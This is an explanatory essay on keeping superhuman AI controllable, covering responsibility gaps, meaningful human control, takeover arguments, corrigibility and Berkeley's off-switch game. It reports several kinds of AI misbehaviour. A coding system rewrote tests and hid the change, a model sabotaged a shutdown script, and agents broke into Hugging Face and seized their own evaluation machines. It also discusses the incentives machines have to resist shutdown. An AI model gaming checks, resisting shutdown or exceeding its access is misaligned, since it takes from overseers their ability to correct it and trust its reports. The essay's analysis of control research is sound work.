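# Keeping AI that surpasses human intelligence responsible and controllable: the question for companies and universities

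## What strong AI, responsibility and control mean

Companies research artificial intelligence (AI) mostly for near-term products and revenue, and universities mostly for near-term papers and grants. Some of this research leads towards systems more capable than the people who build them. Could those people still stop or correct such a system, and who would answer for the harm if they could not? Both questions concern the institutions as much as the machines, and both depend on terms that people use loosely.

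Here, strong AI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Engineers and journalists more often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some philosophers reserve "strong AI" for a machine that has a mind, but nothing below depends on whether a machine has one. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Others set different thresholds. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as wanting AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", while *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) uses the word for intelligence greater than the sum of all human intelligence. A system could outperform every individual expert and still fall short of humanity's combined effort, so a company's promise to take special care "before superintelligence"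 means little unless the company says how it will test for superintelligence.

Forecasters disagree about how near superintelligence is. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the remaining gaps are know-how, plumbing and experimentation. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in October that it could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also notes that there are many sceptics. By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to agree limits on how smart such systems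 get, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported. But Turner also calls AI's abilities "spiky", and Outlook India points out that current systems still make basic errors in long projects and that none has yet developed its own successor unaided. Ross King, who builds robot scientists, expects AI to make Nobel-quality discoveries ahead of a 2050 target, but in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) he still ranks human scientists higher at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. Wang's main evidence is also uncertain. An Anthropic mathematician claimed on 21 November to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude, but Raj described the proof as still under scrutiny, and Outlook India described the hypothesis as unsolved. Several of these forecasters work or have worked for the companies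 concerned, which gives them both inside knowledge and a stake.

"Responsible AI" can mean a machine that behaves well. Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct of this kind in September 2026, which forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown (researchers call a disposition to accept both "corrigibility"). The term can also mean that identifiable people have a duty to prevent harm from the system and must answer for any harm that occurs. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call Microsoft's rule the right one for the machine, then ask who holds the off switch and who decides to use it. The machine's good behaviour cannot settle those questions, because even a model that always accepts shutdown keeps running until someone shuts it down.

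One way to merge the two readings would be to make the machine a legal person that answers for itself. The European Parliament suggested something similar in 2017. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) gives the reason for caution: a manufacturer could then argue that the machine should pay the damages, and a machine that owns nothing could not pay them. The people who designed its autonomy could use its legal status to avoid responsibility.

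### The responsibility gap

An older worry is that no human can fairly be held responsible either. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the ordinary way of finding someone to blame. We hold a person responsible only for what she controlled, and control requires that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. This works well enough for ordinary machines, where the operator is responsible for the result if the machine runs as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operating manual marks the point where control passes from the manufacturer to the operator, but a machine that keeps learning after it is sold has no such manual.

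Matthias imagines a successor to Sony's toy robot dog AIBO that can adjust its gait to improve its performance. It learns by trial and error to gallop, because galloping saves battery. While galloping through the flat, it hits a small child and injures him. The parents only switched on a toy, and the programmer wrote no instruction to gallop and could not have predicted that the dog would. The gallop is not a defect in the usual sense either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody can justly be blamed.

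*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. It holds that neither the developer nor the user who assigned the task can predict what an agent will do, because its aims may differ from theirs, an outsider may have planted instructions, or it may make a mistake. Philosophers disagree about how serious the resulting responsibility gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts them into fatalists, who hold that nothing can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it, with constructive proposals in between.

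The argument seems strong for the particular act, since nobody could foresee this gallop and this child, but much weaker for the decision to sell. In a footnote about another example, a learning lift, Matthias grants that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of that type without proper warning of the dangers. He then sets the point aside, adding that there may have been no safe alternative on offer. For superhuman AI, the footnote matters more than the main text, because a developer may be unable to predict what a system will do and know this. Releasing the system anyway is an ordinary decision, and the developer could at least wait instead.

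### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned this into a design problem. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political and legal debate on autonomous weapons (Veluwenkamp, 2022, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*). Many states agreed that humans should keep such control, but policy-makers had no detailed account of what it was. Putting a person "in the loop" does not secure it, because someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but decides nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

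The system must *track* human reasons, which means it must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, and keep doing so when the circumstances change. One example of a system that fails to track the right features is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It got the answers right by looking for snow, since most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Shown a husky in the snow, it would have answered "wolf". A good test record therefore does not establish tracking, which also depends on what the system would have done in different circumstances.

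The system's acts must also *trace* back to at least one person who designs, deploys or uses it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. A drunk driver, for example, cannot control the car at the moment of the crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink. The reply to Matthias is therefore that lacking control at the moment of harm does not excuse a person who had it earlier and knowingly gave it up.

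The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overrate what it can do. Between them, the two groups have the knowledge and the willingness to answer for the weapon's use, but a responsibility gap remains because nobody has both. The same split could occur in a laboratory between the engineer who ran the tests and the executive who approves the release.

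One limit of the account is that meaningful human control does not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack keeps meaningful control of it, which is why he is guilty. A harder problem is specific to strong AI. The tracing condition requires someone who can understand what the system is capable of, and there may be no such person if the system is more capable than its makers. The system would then be outside meaningful human control from the day of release, however well it behaved. This is a strict standard, but it places the failure at a point when somebody could have acted.

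### Technical and institutional control

Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, distinguish two kinds of control. Technical control means that someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Institutional control depends on technical control, because even a determined board cannot stop a system it cannot monitor. An organization can, however, have technical control without institutional control. For example, the system may have a working off switch, but the employee who sees a reason to use it may need permission from a committee that won't meet until after the launch.

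People control an AI system only while stopping or correcting it would still change the outcome. If a step is irreversible, they must be able to prevent it before it happens. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

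Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose, and they concede that no theory they cite shows their proposed remedies would work. Their questions can stand without the remedies:

1. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who has to answer for a yes?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can that person or body do in case of disagreement?
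3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

The first question is who, by name, has the power to stop training or release, even if competitors carry on. A right to recommend a delay does not count. Philosophers have long disputed whether a company can act. As Fourie relates, Peter French held that a corporation's rules and chain of command make a decision the corporation's own, and Velasquez replied that actions always originate in its members. Naming a person avoids this dispute. It also addresses Fourie's complaint that nobody has attributed the 2026 security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic either to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests. The companies did report the incidents, but Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, which is giving an explanation, from accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to some consequence.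 The named person could become a scapegoat, so Rosenbacke and colleagues say a review should judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, regardless of the outcome.

On the second question, they found that outsiders at most laboratories could ask, warn or publish but could not stop anything. An outsider whom the company pays, or can dismiss, is also poorly placed to disagree with it. Bank supervisors, their main comparison, have independent funding and escalating powers, from sending a letter to withdrawing a licence.

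The third question concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI. People may fail to understand what they have built, perhaps because of a limit of the science, or they may choose to build the next system before they have finished checking the last. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish how long a system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They admit that these figures do not measure safety, since a long review can still be a bad one. They want to catch "review debt", meaning unresolved findings from one generation of systems that pass into the next.

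By their standard, an answer to any of the three needs an identifiable owner, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested under observation. If nobody has done either, admitting that is enough.

### Why the question falls to researchers and their employers

Governments write the laws and customers decide what to do with a product, but this discussion begins with the laboratory because many decisions come before release. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that release is the last of possibly hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Researchers and their managers make these earlier decisions, see the results before anyone else does and can still change course easily. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue for the same reason that moral requirements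 should shape a technology while people are designing it.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adds a gap in active responsibility to Matthias's gap in blame. This gap arises when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm from it, or lack the ability or motive to fulfil that duty. The paper's example is engineers and managers who look only at the technical benefits. A university researcher with no product to sell can be in the same position, and she also has to consider what she publishes, since she cannot take back a published method.

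The developer shares responsibility with others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the parties behind an automated car: the driver, the manufacturer, two software suppliers, the other drivers whose data improved the system, a standards agency, a government regulator and a licensing body. Each may have a good excuse when the car crashes. With advanced AI, the chain also includes the investors who fund the work and the hospitals, banks and ministries that act on the AI's output. People can still be held responsible when responsibility is spread this way, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show with the case of a pilot. He ought to check before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do his duty, and if he skips the check, a later collision can be traced back to him. But he relies on engineers and inspectors for much of what he checks, and if they failed him, the collision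 can be traced back to them. The designers therefore have a duty to give him a system he can inspect. A hospital that buys an AI model can appoint a doctor with the power to overrule it, but the hospital will struggle to discover a fault that the developer saw in testing and did not report.

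## The argument for keeping superhuman AI under control, and the objections

The argument for keeping superhuman AI under control starts from the possibility that a very capable system would obstruct attempts to recall it. If developers could always repair a fault after release, superhuman AI would be an ordinary product safety problem, like faulty brakes, which a manufacturer can fix by recalling the cars. People made parts of the argument for control before the field of AI had a name.

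### From Turing to Christiano

Alan Turing told a discussion society in Manchester in about 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He offered more of a prediction than an argument, because he did not explain why the machines' aims might conflict with ours.

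Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave part of the reason in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A draughts program had already learned to beat the man who wrote it. Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. He worried mainly about speed, since people may criticize a machine's decisions long after the criticism could have made a difference. The delay before OpenAI's engineers understood their agents' traffic is a recent example.

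I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But a machine that truthfully explains how to control it is already largely under control, so Good assumed much of the control he hoped the machine would help people achieve.

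In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that a superhuman AI would be docile by default. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that most final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak, because doing so serves its aims, and stops once it is strong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained the problem in more familiar terms in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually build a machine to optimise an objective that they supply, and if they supply the wrong one, a more capable optimiser produces a worse result.

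Paul Christiano gave the current version of this argument in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself. He first claimed that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do today, and that even Donald Trump would be as unable to stop them as an ordinary citizen would be to stop the US military. He would put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes for much better odds, but thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

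Unlike Turing and Good, who had to speculate about their machines, Christiano can point to measurements. In a Center for AI Safety test that uses freelance jobs of about ten hours, AI systems completed fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Christiano now gives sustained acceleration about a two-thirds chance, up from a half two months earlier, though he has little confidence in the data. Some of the best evidence is private, so outsiders have to take part of the case on trust. He said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results.

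### The argument step by step

The versions differ in emphasis, but they share roughly this structure:

1. Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals, in the sense that they choose actions for their effects on some outcome.
2. The goals that people manage to give them will be imperfect versions of what people want.
3. Most goals give a system a reason to prevent people from stopping or altering it.
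4. A system more capable than its makers may defeat their attempts to correct it after release.
5. So developers must solve the problem of control before they build such a system, and because the research takes long, they must start early.

The argument assumes that capable systems will pursue goals, which is not obvious. A program that only predicts the next word has no clear goal, and Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services with no overall agent. Companies have instead built agents, because customers want tasks done. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) describes bots that compare insurance plans, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. A system that takes many steps towards a result has a goal in the minimal sense the argument requires. So the assumption seems true of the systems companies now sell, though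 partly because companies chose to build them that way.

There is plenty of evidence that the goals are imperfect. Training rewards high scores, and Christiano argues that this produces models that pursue them, increasingly by cheating and lying. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Yascha Mounk in an interview about users who had instructed a coding system to solve the problem instead of changing the tests that checked the solution. The system admitted the mistake, then changed the tests again and hid the change. Such reports from users are anecdotal, but there is also experimental evidence. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Evans and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code and found that it then gave malicious answers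 to questions unrelated to code. It did so about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a user who asked for insecure code for a class. Small differences in training can apparently change a model's behaviour far outside the task.

An imperfect goal does not necessarily lead to disaster. Firms survive even though their employees have imperfect goals. Christiano himself described the harms from the recent hacking incidents as "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

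Alex Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about resistance to shutdown in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As a simplified example, suppose a system can reach any of ten outcomes if it stays on and only one if someone switches it off. If each of the eleven outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for its goal, the chance that shutdown is best is only one in eleven. The more options the system has while running, the smaller that chance becomes.

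The argument is weakest in assuming that goals are "equally likely". Developers do not draw goals at random, and Turner has himself warned against applying the theorem directly to trained networks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly objects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the argument assumes a machine with one coherent, narrow goal, while actual models pick up a jumble of humanlike motives from their training text. The experimental evidence is mixed. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The claim about "most goals" is probably too strong for the systems that companies actually train, but the argument only needs it to hold for some of the goals that training produces, and the evidence supports that.

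The argument depends most on the premise that an AI system may be able to stop people from correcting it. Without that premise, developers could release an imperfect system, watch it fail and fix it, as engineers do with most products. Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a plane crash, where investigators study the wreck and improve the design without resistance from the plane, whereas a misaligned AI system might try to stop them. Christiano sees possible advantages for AI in hacking, persuasion and politics, drones and robots, and new weapons. The blog Cold Takes argues that such systems could defeat all of humanity combined if, for whatever reason, they were aimed at that goal. By then many businesses and governments might also depend on the systems they would need to turn off.

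This is also the premise with the least direct evidence. In the July 2026 attack, as Christiano reads it, OpenAI's agents went through much of the sequence that a takeover attempt would follow, up to taking over the computers that ran their own evaluation. But they did not treat people as obstacles, they had no ambition to take over completely, and people did stop them. An optimist could add that companies release systems gradually and learn from the weaker ones, that some AI systems can monitor others, and that superior intelligence does not by itself provide factories or soldiers. These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover would be easy, but they do not show that correction would work, because lessons from weaker systems help only if stronger ones fail in similar ways. Yudkowsky says in *a transcription of the ted talk by eliezer yudkowsky* that people would have to get an unprecedented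 engineering problem right on the "first critical try". Developers could rehearse, but they could not be sure that the rehearsal resembled the real attempt.

If there is a serious chance that correction would fail, control has to come first. How long the research will take is a separate matter. Christiano told BetaKit in October that his best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, "will probably break down at some point". He put his research centre's chance of finding an alternative closer to 10% than to 50%. AI might speed up this research too, but he expects that people will soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow, so they would depend on AI systems to check other AI systems. That is the third question for institutions set out earlier.

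In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith split a similar argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplying these gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. He gave the lowest probability, 40%, to the claims that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use, and that the failures would grow until people lost power altogether. The numbers are personal judgements, but they show that someone can doubt every step and still arrive at a risk too high for any airline to accept.

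### Could anyone prove a system safe?

Some people think mathematics has already settled whether superhuman AI can be controlled. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and co-authors proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will harm people. They built on Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

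The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that a procedure called Harm always gives the right answer. For any program T and any input, we can write a new program that first runs T on that input in a sealed simulation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so Harm cannot exist.

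The proof is sound, but the paper's title claims more than the proof establishes. The proof shows that every checking procedure fails on some program, but it does not show that there is a program about which nobody can prove anything, let alone that this is true of every advanced AI system. No general procedure can decide whether any given program will stop, but a program that only prints one word clearly will. Engineers write programs in restricted forms so that they can prove things about them. In 2009, for instance, a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. A checker may also answer "cannot tell", and the developer can then refuse to run the program. This approach rejects some harmless programs, but it does not require a checker that can decide every case.

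However, a system that runs any program a user gives it is still subject to the general problem, because its behavior depends on that program. A designer would have to limit which programs it accepts, which would make the system less useful.

None of this makes present systems safe. Developers train large neural networks without designing them so that their safety can be proved, and the lack of a formal definition of harm may be the greater obstacle in practice. But the theorem does not excuse a company, because a company only has to judge the program it has built, not every possible program, and it could have built a different one.

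### Objections

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars: the problem was too far off to work on. Russell replied that the world is already putting enormous resources into the journey, and that travellers to Mars should ask what they will breathe before they leave. Ng's objection had more force in 2015 than it does now. In 2016, researchers' median estimate gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024, that date had moved up to 2042, according to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

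Ng still had a point that early research may address the wrong kind of machine. One test of this is Christiano's method, which he helped to invent at OpenAI years before anyone had a system that was hard to control. It proved useful, but its main use was commercial. According to BetaKit, Geoffrey Hinton told reporters when introducing Christiano that the method made the public release of chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Early safety research therefore also helped to speed up the development of the AI it was meant to prepare for.

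Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that machines would have no drive to dominate, because people evolved that drive as social animals and intelligence alone does not produce it. This seems right, but the argument for control does not depend on such a drive. In an online exchange that year, Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, and a person who might switch it off first. Suppose fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, the chance that the person will switch the robot off is *p*, and disabling the switch carries a penalty of *c*. The robot then gains by disabling the switch whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If the designer never thought to set a penalty, *c* is zero, and any chance of shutdown gives the robot a reason to disable the switch.

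LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave out such safeguards, and that designers could add new ones when they saw bad behaviour. In effect, he wants a large *c*. But the designer must then attach that cost to every way of avoiding shutdown, including hiding a fault or persuading the person to wait, and must be able to add what he forgot. By this point the two men no longer disagree about whether machines have instincts. They disagree about how hard the engineering is, and LeCun's confidence depends on correction after release, which is the very thing in doubt. (Russell's own proposal, the off-switch game, makes the machine uncertain about what people want.)

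Another objection is that "superintelligence" is too vague to be dangerous, since intelligence is not a single scale and a system may prove theorems while failing at long projects. The term is vague, as the competing thresholds quoted earlier show, but the danger does not depend on how it is defined. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. It focuses on whether people acting together could still stop a system's effects after it was deployed. A company can test a system for specific abilities that bear on this, such as breaking into computers or copying itself, without defining intelligence.

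Critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern in the US, where 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival but people worried much more about others using AI to do harm.

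So the objection fails as a claim about what the public thinks after reading headlines, but the experiments did not measure budgets or legislators' time. A laboratory that moves five researchers from studying bias to studying loss of control has five fewer working on bias. Some work serves both purposes, though, such as better methods for seeing why a model gave an answer, which would help a refused loan applicant as well as someone looking for hidden aims in the model.

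The last objection, from people who accept most of the argument, is that nobody should build superhuman AI if nobody knows how to control it. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, and Yudkowsky wants an international ban on large training runs. Zhou Zhihua, a leading Chinese computer scientist, also thinks researchers should not build strong AI. Amodei complains that some of the most vocal people in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

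The undecidability proof does not supply that evidence, and neither does anything else so far. But the people who want to build superhuman AI also lack evidence that they can control it, and they are the ones proposing to act. The argument is that control must come before the system, which implies that developers should not proceed if control is impossible or comes too late. Christiano leans towards slowing development already, and keeping it slow until companies and governments are secure and well organised enough to halt it at a more dangerous stage. Whether one laboratory can slow down alone is a separate question.

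### How many researchers share the concern

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about this argument since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, included an excerpt from Russell. The group ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Of these, 2,052 (about 10%) answered, and the analysis covered 1,580 after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

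The survey asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10% and the mean was about 18%. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. These figures include the chance that people survive without power, though the figures are often quoted as the chance that AI kills everyone.

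The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean had risen by only about two points, from the 16.2% reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The spread of answers is more informative. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That conclusion is fair if one wants a single estimate, but the disagreement matters less for a company's duties, since few of these researchers seem willing to rule the outcome out.

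The low response rate may bias the survey, because people who fear AI may be keener to answer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the previous round for such bias and found similar response rates in most groups, but the check cannot show what people who never replied think. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave a median date of 2042 when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. A 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a good reason not to put much trust in respondents' estimates of the probability of extinction.

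The sample also probably has too few people from the frontier companies, which now publish less at those venues, though it is unclear which way this biases the result. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But Irving spoke in an interview series whose makers admit its sample is unrepresentative, and colleagues who think the risk is tiny have less reason to give interviews.

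The answers also predate the hacking incidents of 2026 and the recent jump in AI mathematics. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in a newer Cybernews poll, from October 2026, 30.4% of researchers thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. The poll had only 103 respondents. Individual estimates can also change quickly. In September, Christiano gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae, and two months later he was calling the three-year risk high. He acknowledges that such figures are not based on a model.

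The survey's question about priorities required less guesswork. The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more or much more priority rose from 47% in 2016 to 72% in the 2024 round. The 2016 survey defined safety research broadly, as work aimed at reducing AI's risks instead of improving its capabilities, so respondents who wanted more of it did not necessarily accept Russell's argument. More respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread (83%) than in powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace.

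## Universities: Berkeley's work on machines that accept being switched off

Yann LeCun expected designers to add a penalty for each way a machine might avoid shutdown. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sought a design in which letting people switch the machine off would already serve its goal, so that no such list of penalties would be needed. Their university centre has no product to sell, which makes it a fair test of what universities can contribute to controlling systems they cannot afford to build.

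### The centre at Berkeley

Russell and other academics from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in August 2016. Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, wanted to change the field's habit of writing down an objective and building a machine to optimise it. The centre would instead study value alignment. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes this as training machines to understand what a person really wants, so that they don't rely only on their initial programming. According to the launch statement, as reported on another research project's blog (TerraSwarm, 2016), AI systems "must remain under human control".

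The approach has three principles, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still starts from them. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It begins uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do. If someone presses its off switch, the machine can treat that as evidence of what they prefer.

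Most of the founding money for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* gives the sum as $5,555,550, or about $1.1 million a year over five years. The Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute also gave grants. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years so that CHAI could expand its research and train more students. Because the centre runs on grants, it doesn't need customers, but it depends heavily on Open Philanthropy.

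Russell still directs CHAI, and Mark Nitzberg is its executive director. The other faculty members work at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. CHAI invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

### What corrigibility requires

Researchers had begun work on the off switch before CHAI existed. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. A corrigible system at least tolerates people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It tends to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least to report it. Any new system it builds must also be corrigible.

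For the narrower problem of a machine with a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make people press it.
4. It builds other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

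Even the first three are hard to satisfy together. Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing its task and 2 for shutting down on command, and people will press the shutdown button with probability one half. Its expected score is 6. If it could stop people from pressing the button by losing 1 point, its expected score would be 9, so it has a reason to do so. If shutting down is instead worth 20 points, the machine can expect 15 by behaving normally and 20 by making sure that somebody presses the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

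If the reward is exactly 10, the machine gains nothing from either kind of trick. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford and co-wrote the 2015 paper, had proposed this solution in 2010, calling it "utility indifference". But a machine that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working or to build one into a successor. If AI builds AI, a single successor without a button would undo the work. *Human Control* (2023) found that no existing algorithm met all the criteria, although the Berkeley approach did so in some toy problems.

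### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, all at Berkeley, gave the machine a different reason to accept shutdown. Its model belongs to a family of games in which a person and a machine are both scored according to the person's preferences, which only the person fully knows.

The machine proposes some act whose value to the person is *U*. It does not know *U*, but it assigns probabilities to the possible values. It can go ahead and act, which is worth *U*, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, meaning that it tells the person what it proposes and waits. A rational person then allows the act if *U* is positive and switches the machine off if *U* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, and its expected value is

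E[max(*U*, 0)],

which is never less than the expected value of acting, E[*U*], and never less than 0. If the machine gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes, deferring is strictly better than either alternative.

As an example, suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| The machine's choice | If the act is good (0.8) | If the act is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
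|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Even when the machine calculates that an act is probably good, it does better by first letting a person decide whether to switch it off. The whole gain comes from cases where the act is bad and the person has information the machine lacks. If she pressed the switch at random, her decision would carry no information and the machine would gain nothing by waiting for it.

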